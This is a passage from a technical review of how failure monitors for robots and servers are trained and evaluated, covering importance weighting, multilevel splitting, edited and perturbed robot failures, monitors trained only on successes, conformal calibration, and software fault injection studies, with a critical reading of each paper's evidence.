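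However, the chain can move from one failure mode to another only through changes that each still end in failure. A chain that starts from a fall caused by a push may take a very long time to reach a trip on a cable. In the hovering example, the chain's output still showed traces of the adversary's bias toward some directions.

### Large networks can ignore the weights

Even accurate importance weights may not affect the monitor. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, it had no clear effect. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while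 networks trained with the same importance weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached the same conclusion in a small replication.

Importance weights affect a model by changing which training errors it makes. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, there are no errors left for the weights to change. Further training then pushes the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example a weight of 100 is like adding 99 copies of it, which doesn't change where the nearest examples are, so the boundary ends up in the same place. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect theoretically.

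Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. For an example classified correctly by a margin z, this loss is close to exp(−z), so a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 100, or 4.6, which matters less as margins grow. With a loss of 1/z, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin is. In their experiments, losses of this second type improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

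In their theoretical analysis, though, the best weights differed from the statistically correct ones. If one class was ten times as common as the other in training, the rarer class needed a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. A developer would have to tune such weights on data that resemble the deployed policy's failures, and the developer doesn't have those data.

How much this matters depends on the monitor. If it receives only a few sensor readings, similar readings will sometimes be followed by a fall and sometimes not. The monitor can't fit every outcome, so the weights still affect it. A large network that receives camera images can memorise each run, in which case the weights have little effect and its scores are no longer probabilities. Stopping training early preserves the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large network parameters restores some of it, as does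 batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. But the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights, so a weight of 100 no longer has a definite meaning.

Weights on states are also less necessary than weights on outcomes. Wang and colleagues cite an older result that, if a model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, unweighted training is best as the amount of data grows. If a monitor has learned the correct chance of failure in every state, its predictions stay correct however often each state occurs. If a developer has relabelled the data by letting the deployed policy finish each run, dropping the state weights as well may therefore do little harm, provided that the data cover the relevant states.

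If the developer does want to weight states, there are enough successful deployed runs to estimate how common the ordinary states are. However, the weights are hard to estimate from raw images. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) first learns a compact representation of the input, then estimates the weights from that. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. It assumes that the same input has the same chance of failure in both sets of data, so it can't replace the relabelling.

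### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* runs the deployed policy with its ordinary randomness, abandons the runs that stay furthest from failure and continues copies of the ones that come closest. The method treats a rare failure as a series of less rare events. If one run in ten leans past 5 degrees, one in ten of those leans past 10 degrees, and two more stages each have the same probability, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Estimating these four probabilities takes far fewer runs than waiting for the final event.

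Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied this to a self-driving car. They measure the distance to failure with a formula that scores how comfortably a run satisfies a traffic rule, with negative scores for violations. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate 250 runs and record each run's lowest score so far at every moment.
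2. Discard the 25 safest runs, and set a threshold at the score that separates them from the rest.
3. To replace each discarded run, pick a surviving one at random, copy it up to the moment when its score first fell below the threshold, and simulate the rest afresh.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a lower threshold each time, until the threshold reaches zero.
5. Multiply together the share of runs that survived each stage, here 0.9, and the share of the final runs that break the rule.

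The car had to change lanes on a motorway to avoid a stationary obstacle while other vehicles cut in. All the randomness came from its vision system. A statistical model, fitted to 65,500 examples of a real lidar detector's output, simulated which vehicles the system missed and the size of its position errors for the others. The table gives estimated violations per million runs. The "true" figures come from 100,000 random runs.

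| Rule | True | Random testing, 250 runs | Fixed importance sampler | Learned importance sampler | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9,100 | 12,000 | 0.01 | 7 | 8,800 |
| No unnecessary braking | 2,000 | 0 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | 1,500 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3,600 | 0 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 4,700 |
| Don't go faster than traffic on the left | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 350 |

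The fixed importance sampler missed half the obstacles and added noise to the positions of the rest. Over 40 steps, its weights degenerated much as in the Gaussian example, and its estimate for the first rule was 650,000 times too low. The learned sampler, which used the cross-entropy method, found more violations of the third rule with each round, while its estimate of their probability fell. This suggests that it was concentrating on a small group of very unlikely failures. A monitor trained on those failures would have learned little about the likely ones.

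Splitting did much better than the importance samplers, but the comparison with random testing makes it look better than it is. It discards a tenth of the runs at each stage, so it needs about 45 to 95 stages for these rules, and therefore between 1,400 and 2,600 simulations, many of them partial. The same number of complete random runs would have found roughly 12, 3 and 6 violations of the first three rules, and their estimates would probably have varied less than splitting's. For the rarest rule, splitting's estimate was seven times too high on average, and its standard deviation over five repetitions was even larger.

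The advantage appears when failures are rarer, because the number of stages grows with the logarithm of the rarity. A one-in-a-billion failure would take about 200 stages and 5,000 simulations, while random runs would produce one such failure per billion on average.

Splitting also suits monitor training because it leaves the policy and its noise unaltered. With enough runs, the final failures therefore occur in their natural proportions and have equal weights. A developer could train a monitor on some of these failures and use the others to estimate natural recall directly. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated only probabilities, so their work doesn't show how good such a monitor would be.

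But the failures are not independent, because copies share their early history. A hundred falls might all descend from one stumble. Innes and Ramamoorthy also found that discarding too many or too few runs at a time could leave every run with the same score, so the algorithm had no closer runs to copy. The main difficulty is choosing a good measure of distance. If the warehouse robot's distance to failure is measured by its angle of lean, the algorithm will keep copying the runs that sway. A robot about to catch its toe on a cable isn't leaning, so splitting will discard that run early. Including the clearance under each foot in the measure would help, but only a developer who had already thought of trips would include it. In the two-region test by Arief and colleagues, splitting underestimated the failure probability by 30 to 40%.

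### Training on ordinary runs in stages

The most direct way to avoid a mismatch is to collect ordinary runs until they contain enough failures. Bai and colleagues, whose monitor for a simulated walker was described at the start, did this with fully trained policies for the walker and a lunar lander. The lander's data were almost as imbalanced as the walker's, with 12,600 harmless samples for each critical one. A network can achieve a low loss on such data by treating every sample as harmless.

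They therefore trained in three stages:

1. A network learns to give critical samples higher scores than harmless ones, and a threshold removes the samples that are obviously harmless.
2. A classifier trains on all the critical samples and the harmless ones that the first stage failed to remove. One branch of it sees both classes equally often, the other sees them in their actual proportions, and the classifier combines the two.
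3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the last layers, using only runs that ended in failure. Most samples in those runs are still harmless, but there are far fewer of them.

| | Lander: critical samples caught | Lander: harmless samples cleared | Walker: critical samples caught | Walker: harmless samples cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 99.27% | 95.02% | 87.60% | 79.35% |
| After stage 2 | 99.13% | 98.41% | 90.12% | 88.72% |
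| After stage 3 | 99.18% | 99.06% | 93.09% | 91.66% |

The stages cut the lander's false alarms by about four fifths with almost no loss of recall. But at the class imbalance in the training data, the lander's monitor would still raise about 120 false alarms for each true one, a precision of 0.8%. The walker's precision would be even lower, as the earlier calculation showed. Transfer does not explain this low precision, because these monitors were trained on failures of the policy they monitor.

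The paper also reports an area under the curve of 0.985 for the lander and 0.716 for the walker. The 0.716 can't be the AUROC for the walker results in the table, because any score that catches 93% of critical samples while flagging 8% of harmless ones has an AUROC of at least 0.85. It may have been computed only on the difficult samples left over from the first stage.

Collecting ordinary runs was feasible because these policies fail fairly often. The warehouse robot falls only once in 100,000 runs of 3,000 steps each. If one state in each failed run counts as critical, there are 300 million harmless states for each critical one, about 19,000 times the imbalance in the walker's data.

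### Costs and assumptions

| Method | What it requires | What drives the cost | How it can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting noisy runs | Action probabilities for both policies, and some randomness in the deployed one | Grows exponentially with the length of the run | A few runs have nearly all the weight |
| Learned importance sampler | Control of the simulator's randomness, with known probabilities | Training the sampler; harder with long runs and many dimensions | It misses a failure mode and reports a small error |
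| Deep-PrAE | Roughly Gaussian disturbances, and no failure that becomes safe when made more extreme | Finding the most likely point in each part of the dangerous region | The assumption is false, so the bound is too |
| Markov chain | A failure to start from, and control of the randomness | About ten million runs in the published examples | It stays in one failure mode |
| Multilevel splitting | A simulator that can save and restart runs, some randomness, and a measure of distance to failure | Grows with the logarithm of the rarity | Sudden failures never look close until they happen |
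| Ordinary runs | Nothing beyond the system itself | Grows in proportion to the rarity | Modes rarer than the sample can show are absent |

Weighting the noisy runs isn't feasible for the warehouse robot because a one-minute run has 3,000 steps. Splitting is better if the simulator can restart from a saved state and the developer can list several ways the robot might approach a fall, each with its own measure of distance to the fall. Relabelled noisy runs can add unusual states that splitting misses. The developer still needs ordinary runs to set the alarm threshold.

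In a simulator, all of these methods recover the simulator's proportions, which may differ from those in the warehouse. If the simulated floor is slippery once in 1,000 steps and the real one is slippery once in 100, even perfect weights will give an estimated slip rate about ten times too low.

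## Do robot monitors trained on perturbed executions catch the policy's own failures?

Developers of robot arms depend less on a simulator's proportions than the warehouse robot's developer does, because they have thousands of recordings of successful work, some from real robots, and can edit a recording until the robot fails. Arms also fail far more often than the warehouse robot, so their developers could test a monitor on natural failures, but few have. The most striking result in favour of edited failures comes from a test set that contained no natural ones.

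### Turning a success into a failure

A recorded demonstration is a list of commands, such as those that make an arm reach for a cup, grip it, carry it and let go. A developer copies the list, changes part of it and has the robot carry out the new version. Xu and colleagues, whose experiment with mislabelled runs came up earlier, use six edits in a method they call CureWM:

- reaching past the object;
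- gripping too weakly;
- letting the object slip while carrying it;
- wobbling on contact;
- tilting the wrist;
- letting go too early.

Each edit comes in five strengths. The commands before the edit stay the same, so the edited run begins just as the successful one did.

The developer has to run the edited commands to find out whether they fail. In Xu and colleagues' simulated test set, only 484 of 1,680 edited runs failed. Half of the runs with an early release failed, but only 12 of the 280 with a slip did. Weakening the grip caused no failures at the second-lowest edit strength, but 40 of 56 runs failed at the next. The full-strength slip caused a failure in all ten runs on a physical arm moving a cup, but in only 5 of 56 runs in the simulator. That comparison is loose because the tasks were different. Still, a developer who had guessed which edited runs failed would have mislabeled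 many of them.

Recordings from real robots are harder to edit because the original scene no longer exists. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the written instruction so that it no longer matches what the robot did. It also replaces the final image with the first one, so that the robot appears to have achieved nothing. These labels don't need to be checked by executing the task, but the examples can't show a robot fumbling or dropping something. To produce those failures, *Guardian* alters the robot's movements in a simulator.

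Edited runs also differ from natural failures in what happens after the mistake. The commands are fixed, so an arm that drops the cup continues with an empty gripper. A policy that responds to what it observes may pick the cup up again, so its natural failures are only the mistakes it didn't recover from. An edited run's label therefore records whether the fixed commands failed, but the monitor has to predict whether the policy would have failed.

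### Guardian and AHA on unfamiliar benchmarks

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues trained AHA, a vision-language model that takes pictures and text and answers in text, to recognise failures using perturbed runs in a simulator. Guardian is a later model of the same type, trained on about 31,000 examples from simulated and real robots. It uses pictures taken before and after one step of a task to classify the step as a success or failure, so it detects failures rather than predicting them. It also checks written plans for errors before the robot starts.

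Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian on three sets of real-world examples that it had not trained on. The table gives the accuracy for steps the robot carried out. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model not specifically trained on robot failures. AHA's figure comes from its own developers.

| Benchmark | Examples | Origin of the failures | AHA | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 153 | Staged by a person controlling the robot | 64% | 80% | 86% |
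| RoboVQA | 357 | Not stated | – | 79% | 85% |
| UR5-Fail | 140 | Natural, from a policy attempting 16 tasks | – | 77% | 77% |

Guardian beat GPT-4o on the staged failures but only tied with it on the natural ones in UR5-Fail. With 140 examples, Guardian's true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 70 to 83%, so the test may have missed a small advantage. UR5-Fail also contains 140 plans, on which Guardian scored 89% and GPT-4o 85%, but the errors in those plans came from the same method used to generate the training data, so they are not natural failures.

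Two other models were tested before and after training on Guardian's data, which shows the effect of the training more directly. Cosmos-Reason2 improved from 78% to 82% on RoboFail and from 59% to 65% on the natural failures and successes in UR5-Fail. I-Fail-Sense improved from 43% to 76% on RoboFail but only from 47% to 55% on UR5-Fail, which is still close to guessing. Most of I-Fail-Sense's improvement therefore did not carry over to the policy's own failures.

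Pacaud and colleagues also checked whether their edited failures resemble natural ones. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures from each, and found a similar overall mix of failure modes. But this sample gives every task equal weight, regardless of how often the policy fails at it, so the mix in actual use could be quite different.

The best evidence of transfer comes from an experiment in which Guardian monitored a physical robot arm on three tasks. Whenever Guardian reported a failure, the system could revise its plan or try again, up to three times.

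| Monitor | Successes when undisturbed | Successes when a person moved or swapped objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same base model, not trained on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Nobody perturbed the runs in the second column, so their failures were natural. The base model made the robot perform worse, presumably by interrupting steps that had gone well. Guardian improved its performance, and a difference as large as 44 to 28 is unlikely to be chance. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting plans rather than catching failed movements, and the experiment doesn't measure recall for either.

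### Edited failures against the policy's own

Xu and colleagues compared edited failures with natural ones as training data. They started with Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses a robot's actions, predicts the images that will follow, and gives the predicted outcome a value that should be high for success and low for failure. Accurate values would let the network serve as a monitor, but the released version's values barely differed between success and failure. On a set of simulated tabletop tasks called LIBERO-Goal, they averaged 0.603 for successful runs and 0.601 for failures.

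CureWM trains the network further on its original data plus edited runs (242 failures and 580 successes). With values of 0.5 or less counted as alarms, recall of failures in new edited runs rose from 20% to 70%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 38%. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74. These results are from the best of four trained versions, and the other three caught 57 to 62% of the failures.

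For the comparison, the team ran the released policy 8,000 times and collected 238 failures. It then trained one network on 140 of these and another on 140 edited failures, with the same number of failures from each task. Both training sets also included the original data and the 580 edited successes, and both networks trained for 7,500 steps.

| Failures added | Average value, failed runs | Average value, successful runs | Gap | Failures caught |
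|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 21% |
| The policy's own | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 33% |
| Edited | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 53% |

The edited failures produced a gap nine times as large as the natural failures did, but this doesn't show that they are better training data, because the test favored them. According to the appendix, all 484 failures in the test set were made with the same six edits, at the same strengths and on the same tasks, as the edited training failures. Only the original demonstrations were different. The network trained on natural failures had never seen failures of this kind.

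In this experiment, a monitor trained on the policy's natural failures transferred poorly to edited failures. A deployed monitor trained on edited failures has to transfer from edited failures to natural ones, which the experiment did not measure. The team could have tested this by scoring both networks on the 98 policy failures it had left over, along with some of the policy's ordinary successes.

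The shared training data also disadvantaged the natural failures. Every edited run in that network's training set was a success, so the network may have learned that edited movements are harmless, which is the reverse of the jitter shortcut.

The two kinds of failure also differ in their labels. All of the policy's failures were time-outs, in which the robot had not finished after 300 steps, so the label doesn't show when the run went wrong. It could have been at step 20 or step 250. An edited failure goes wrong at a known point, so the test took the picture from just before the edit and compared the values for the original and edited commands. The edited training data contained many such pairs. But a monitor on a working robot never compares two futures from the same picture, one of which is known to succeed.

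Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show policy failures to be ineffective in general. It does show that edited failures are easier to collect. The team needed about 34 runs of the policy for each natural failure, and 62% of those failures came from just two tasks. Editing produced a failure about every 3.4 runs and covered the tasks more evenly.

A second experiment could be stronger evidence of transfer. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the team tested the network on 225 drawer and door runs not used in its training, 114 of which were failures. AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.84 but fell to 0.78 with longer training. The paper calls these runs rollouts but doesn't say whether the policy failed on its own.

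In RoboCasa, teaching the network about failures also changed the robot's behaviour, because the same network controls the robot. After training on edited grasps alone, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Building a monitor this way can make the policy worse, so a separate network is safer.

On a physical arm, CureWM raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.90 for cup-moving runs, but those failures were edited too. The score also required an image of the end of the successful version of the same run, which isn't available while a robot is working.

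### Leaving out one kind of edit

The policy may fail in a way that none of the edits imitates. Xu and colleagues approximated this case by removing all examples of one edit from the training data and testing on failures of that kind. They trained two networks for each edit. The table combines their two groups of test runs and omits slips while carrying, which had only seven failures.

| Edit left out | Failures | Missed by the released network | Missed after training on the other edits |
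|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | 56 | 71% | 36% and 29% |
| Early release | 67 | 72% | 33% and 40% |
| Wobble on contact | 32 | 72% | 56% and 63% |
| Tilted wrist | 57 | 68% | 72% and 72% |

Networks that had never trained on a weak grip caught about two thirds of the failures it caused. This is probably because a weak grip and an early release both end with the object falling, so examples of one help the networks detect the other. Nothing else in the training data resembled a tilted wrist, and the networks missed the failures it caused as often as before. Transfer seems to depend on whether the failures look alike, even if their causes differ.

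Even this test is easier than the real one, since other edits of the same demonstrations stayed in the training data. The team also reported no false-alarm rates for it, so some of the improvement could come from the network giving every run a lower value. That happened in the main test, where training did include tilted wrists and the network partly learned to treat the tilt itself as a failure. AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false-alarm rate on successful runs with a tilted wrist nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%.

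### Changing the scene instead of the movement

Another approach changes what the policy sees or is told to do, but still lets the policy choose the robot's commands. It builds on SAFE, a method by Gu, Ju and colleagues in which a small network uses the policy's internal activations to estimate the chance that a run will fail. SAFE trains on the deployed policy's own successful and failed runs, so it doesn't have to transfer from a second policy, but the developer has to wait for failures. In one set of 452 training runs, a policy called π0 failed only 16 times.

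*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction. For π0, 15 of the 87 added runs failed. The policy stays in control throughout, so the labels describe its own behaviour in the altered scene.

The test runs also took place under altered conditions. The simulated runs used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the scene in many ways, and the two policies tested failed 36% and 71% of the time on it. The runs on a physical arm included new objects, clutter and different lighting. The experiment therefore measures transfer from one set of altered conditions to another, which is more relevant to a robot that moves to a new building than to one that fails in familiar surroundings.

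The table gives the F1 score, which combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over a range of thresholds.

| Policy and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, physical | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, physical | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Training on perturbed runs helped in all four settings. But for π0 on the physical arm, always predicting failure would have scored higher than either monitor. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report gains in the area under the ROC curve. However, they measure only the part of the curve that their thresholds reach, so a monitor can gain area just by covering a wider range of false-alarm rates.

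They then tried more kinds of alteration, including three types of lighting, three table surfaces, and instructions with passive voice or negation. Pooling these generally worked less well than using the original two kinds, extra objects and simple rewording, although the area under the curve improved for π0.

The apparent harm from variety has other possible explanations. The amount of training stayed fixed, so the monitor saw each example less often when the pool was larger. The new pools also left out the extra objects and simple rewordings, according to the paper's list of the pools' contents, and the original two kinds may just have been closer to the test conditions. Variety within one kind did no harm, since several types of lighting together worked at least as well as any one of them.

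### Recorded failures and half-trained policies

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the movement from a robot's recorded failure, inserts it into a recording of a success, and uses a world model to generate a video of what would follow. If the robot once dropped a reel of electronic parts outside a bin, the new video might show it dropping a different reel onto the table.

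Here too, the result can differ from the plan. Of 108 attempts, 75 gave usable clips of a failure, and six of those showed a failure other than the intended one. The team labelled each clip by what it showed. Unlike executed edits, these clips show only what the world model predicts, and the robot might have behaved differently.

They trained a detector on 66 real recordings, with or without the 75 clips, and tested it on recordings from a separate session.

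| Training data | Failures detected | Successful runs with an alarm | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings, equal numbers of failing and normal moments | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 | 0.31 |
| Real recordings, five normal moments for each failing one | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 | 0.41 |
| Real recordings and generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 | 0.51 |

The clips improved both recall and the false-alarm rate, which changing the threshold could not have done. However, using more normal moments from the real recordings added seven detected failures, while the clips added five. Even if the last detector caught everything the second one did and five more, two equally good detectors would differ that much about one time in 16. Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. They don't say whether the recorded failures were accidental or staged, and the method can't produce examples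 of a failure mode that nobody has recorded.

Half-trained policies, which worked well for finding failures in simulated agents, have also been used with robot arms. In *WORLDGUIDE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures both by disturbing simulated runs and by running early checkpoints. They say the disturbances caused coarse errors, such as knocked-over objects. The checkpoints' failures looked almost like successes until the robot missed a grasp or let go too soon. That would make checkpoints the better source for training a monitor of a competent policy, whose mistakes are likely to be subtle, but the team did not compare the two.

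Liu and colleagues used the failures to train a world model, which helped train a policy and was discarded before deployment. As a check, they fitted a simple classifier to the world model's predictions. It separated held-out failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.81, or 0.87 after extra training on pairs of failed and successful runs that looked alike. In the first third of a task, its AUROC was only 0.60, so it would have given little early warning.

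On a block-stacking task, by contrast, the figure was 0.997 even in the earliest part of the run. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that signs of failure are present from the start. But the 22 successful and 20 failed runs may also have differed in some way unrelated to failure.

### Monitors that need no staged failures

FAIL-Detect, Sentinel and FIPER train only on successful runs, so they involve no transfer from artificial failures. FAIL-Detect learns what the robot's observations look like in successful runs and gives a high score to unlikely ones. Sentinel compares the overlapping parts of successive plans and gives a high score when they are repeatedly inconsistent. It also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task has stalled.

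*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar an observation is by comparing the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random parameters and one trained to match it on successful runs. Their outputs are similar on familiar observations and tend to differ on new ones. The second score measures how scattered the actions are when FIPER samples many from the policy. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores stay high for a while.

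Each monitor needs a threshold, and *conformal calibration* can set one from successful runs alone. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 19 successful runs that the monitor did not train on. The developer sets the threshold at the highest score from any of these runs. If the robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs 999 successful runs, which a reliable robot soon completes.

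The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have collected. All 19 will fall below the 90th percentile of successful runs with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so roughly one developer in seven will have a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

The calculation does not guarantee any level of recall, because it uses no information about failures. If every fall scores lower than the highest-scoring successful run, the monitor will miss all of them and still keep its false alarms to 5%. Römer and colleagues make the same point about their own guarantee.

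They compared the three methods, without Sentinel's vision-language model, on three simulated and two physical tasks. Many of the failures came from altered scenes, with blocks of a different size or a rope turned on its axis, but the policy was unchanged. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the longest run |
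|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | 69% | 35% |
| Sentinel, plan comparison only | 68% | 42% |
| FIPER | 78% | 30% |

For each method, the team chose the settings that worked best across these same tasks, so all the figures are probably a little high. FIPER's result also depends heavily on how it sets its thresholds.

| FIPER's threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
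| Band around the average score at each moment | 72% | 16% | Yes |
| One level for the whole run | 59% | 13% | Yes |
| Separate limit at each moment | 91% | 35% | No |

The calibration targeted false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, averaging 5.5%, but even the thresholds with a guarantee produced more than twice that average. This is probably because many of the successful test runs took place in altered scenes, while the calibration runs did not. FIPER's best overall result came from the threshold with no guarantee, which raised an alarm on about a third of the successful runs.

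### Confident mistakes

Monitors trained only on successes can all miss a failure when the observation looks normal and the policy acts consistently. Suppose a warehouse robot trips over a black cable that its camera barely registers on a dark floor. The observation looks like thousands of ordinary ones, so FAIL-Detect gives it a low score and raises no alarm. Sentinel raises none either, because the policy plans a normal step and sticks to that plan, leaving no disagreement to detect. FIPER requires both an unfamiliar observation and scattered actions, so it also stays silent. FIPER also relies on the policy's own image encoder, so it can't detect the cable if the encoder discards it.

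An arm makes the same kind of mistake when it picks up the wrong object in one smooth movement. Sentinel's vision-language model might detect the mistake once the task has stopped progressing. Raising FIPER's alarm when *either* score is high wouldn't help, because both are low. When Römer and colleagues tested this rule with its best threshold, it caught 93% of failures but raised an alarm on 57% of successful runs.

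SAFE can learn to recognise confident mistakes because it trains on outcomes rather than signs of hesitation, but it needs examples of them, and a good policy makes few. Editing is most useful here, since a developer can easily create a recording in which the robot puts the wrong object in the wrong place without hesitating. Guardian trained on such examples. Across four test sets made up mostly of artificial failures, it caught 85% of the cases in which the robot handled the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which the robot left the right object in the wrong place or state.

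## What has software fault injection shown about artificial failures?

Software engineers have been deliberately putting bugs into working programs since the 1990s, long before researchers began editing robots' recordings. Some engineers have also asked how closely the artificial bugs and crashes resemble natural ones, which few robot researchers have done.

### Predicting a crash

A server's operating system tracks hundreds of measurements, such as free memory, open files and disk activity. In *online failure prediction*, a model reads these measurements while the computer runs and warns of a crash or hang in the next few seconds or minutes. The computer can then save its data or restart the failing component. The model is a failure monitor, and the software it watches corresponds to the policy.

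Irrera (2015), in *Fault Injection for Online Failure Prediction Assessment and Improvement*, explains that engineers insert bugs to train failure prediction models because natural failures can take months or years to collect, and by then an update may have changed the system. Public failure data comes from other computers, whose measurements may behave differently.

Early injection tools corrupted memory or processor registers. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) found that such tools could not reproduce about 44% of real software bugs. Engineers therefore began to imitate programmers' mistakes. G-SWFIT, a widely used technique, draws on a study of bugs that developers had fixed in open-source programs. About half of those bugs belonged to a dozen simple types, such as a missing function call or a missing "if" statement. G-SWFIT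 searches the compiled program for places where a programmer could have made such a mistake, and changes the machine code there to imitate it.

Irrera used this technique on a Windows XP machine that was compressing a file or running a set of benchmark programs, injecting one bug into a core system process in each run. In less than a month, 6,000 runs produced 195 crashes and hangs. Most of the bugs did no harm, often because the computer never executed the altered code.

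Even one measurement can give a useful warning. In a separate set of runs, Irrera looked at the amount of memory Windows kept permanently in RAM. This amount was abnormal in 50 of 91 hangs, and in only one of 389 runs that didn't fail. With a more complex workload, it was abnormal in 35 of 63 hangs, but there were 17 false alarms in 545 runs.

### The bug and the crash

Engineers in this field call a bug a *fault* and use *failure* only for when the system stops doing its job. A fault can cause an *error*, an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure.

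Suppose a developer injects a fault by deleting the line of code that frees memory after each request. The server slowly runs out of memory and crashes. A natural leak might come from a subtle timing mistake that no injection tool would produce, but free memory could fall in the same way. An unrealistic fault can therefore cause a realistic failure, and a realistic fault can cause an unrealistic failure if, for example, the test workload keeps running code that users rarely use.

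The monitor's only input is the measurements, so realistic failures matter more for monitoring than realistic faults. But faults are easier to study, and the largest experiments are about them.

### Would the bug have survived testing?

Natella and Cotroneo (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, tested whether injected bugs resemble those that remain in released software, which must have escaped the developers' tests. They inserted bugs with G-SWFIT and ran regression tests, which developers repeat after each change to a program. They counted a bug as unrepresentative if the tests consistently caught it, because developers would have fixed it before release. In more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, up to 72% of the injected bugs were unrepresentative by this standard. The share varied between files and functions, and the team proposed a classifier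 that removes such bugs automatically.

An earlier experiment gave a much lower figure, with only 15% of injected bugs judged unlikely to escape testing in practice. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010), in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, put over 40,000 bugs into a database system and ran its tests two million times. But they counted a bug as representative, meaning that it could realistically escape testing, if no more than half of the tests exposed it. That includes bugs exposed by 40% of the tests, which developers who ran the tests would hardly miss.

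Escaping the tests is also only a minimum requirement. An injected bug that escapes them could still be unlike anything a programmer would write, and the criterion doesn't compare the failures that injected bugs cause with those that real bugs cause.

### Injected crashes and real ones

Kikuchi, Yoshimura and colleagues (2014) compared failures caused by injected bugs with real ones in *Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?* They obtained 43,742 logs of real Linux crashes from the Linux distributor Red Hat. They then injected 50,000 bugs into Linux's file systems, which organise data on disk, and ran a workload 71,470 times. For each crash, they looked at the cause, the request the operating system was handling, and the module where the crash occurred. Their preliminary conclusion was that the injected crashes did not represent the real ones, probably because either the bugs or the workload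 was unrealistic.

Their earlier report in Japanese, *Linux へのソフトウェアフォールトインジェクションの有用性の調査* (2014), compared 5,470 injected crashes with 311 real logs. Out of about 50,000 real logs, only these came from the right type of processor and version of Linux and showed a file-system function in use at the time. The shares in the table are calculated from the report's counts. Ext4 is one of the five file systems tested.

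| Cause of the crash | Real | Injected | Injected, without ext4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code followed an empty pointer | 74% | 32% | 70% |
| The code used another invalid address | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| A consistency check halted the system | 7% | 61% | 13% |
| Division by zero | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Other forbidden operations | 16% | 1% | 3% |

Most of the difference comes from ext4, where a consistency check halted the system in 87% of the injected crashes. Real ext4 crashes can't have followed this pattern, because there were 140 of them and only 22 of all 311 real crashes ended in such a check. About two thirds of the injected ext4 crashes came from one type of bug, the omission of a small piece of an algorithm, so one tool setting may have produced much of the gap. Without ext4, empty pointers are about as common in the injected crashes as in the real ones, but the forbidden operations in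 the last row are still only a fifth as common.

The real and injected crashes also occurred in different places. The kernel's general-purpose library code accounted for 19% of the real crashes and 1% of the injected ones. The way the team selected crashes may explain some of this difference. They injected bugs only into the file systems' own code, but they included a real crash log if any file-system function was in use at the time of the crash, so some of the real crashes probably came from bugs elsewhere in Linux.

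All the injected crashes happened while the computer was running one benchmark suite, which is unlikely to use a file system as thousands of customers do. More importantly for a monitor, the team compared crash logs, which describe the moment of the crash. They didn't compare measurements from the seconds or minutes before it, which a predictor uses. Two crashes with different logged causes could both follow the same steady loss of free memory.

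### Testing the training data

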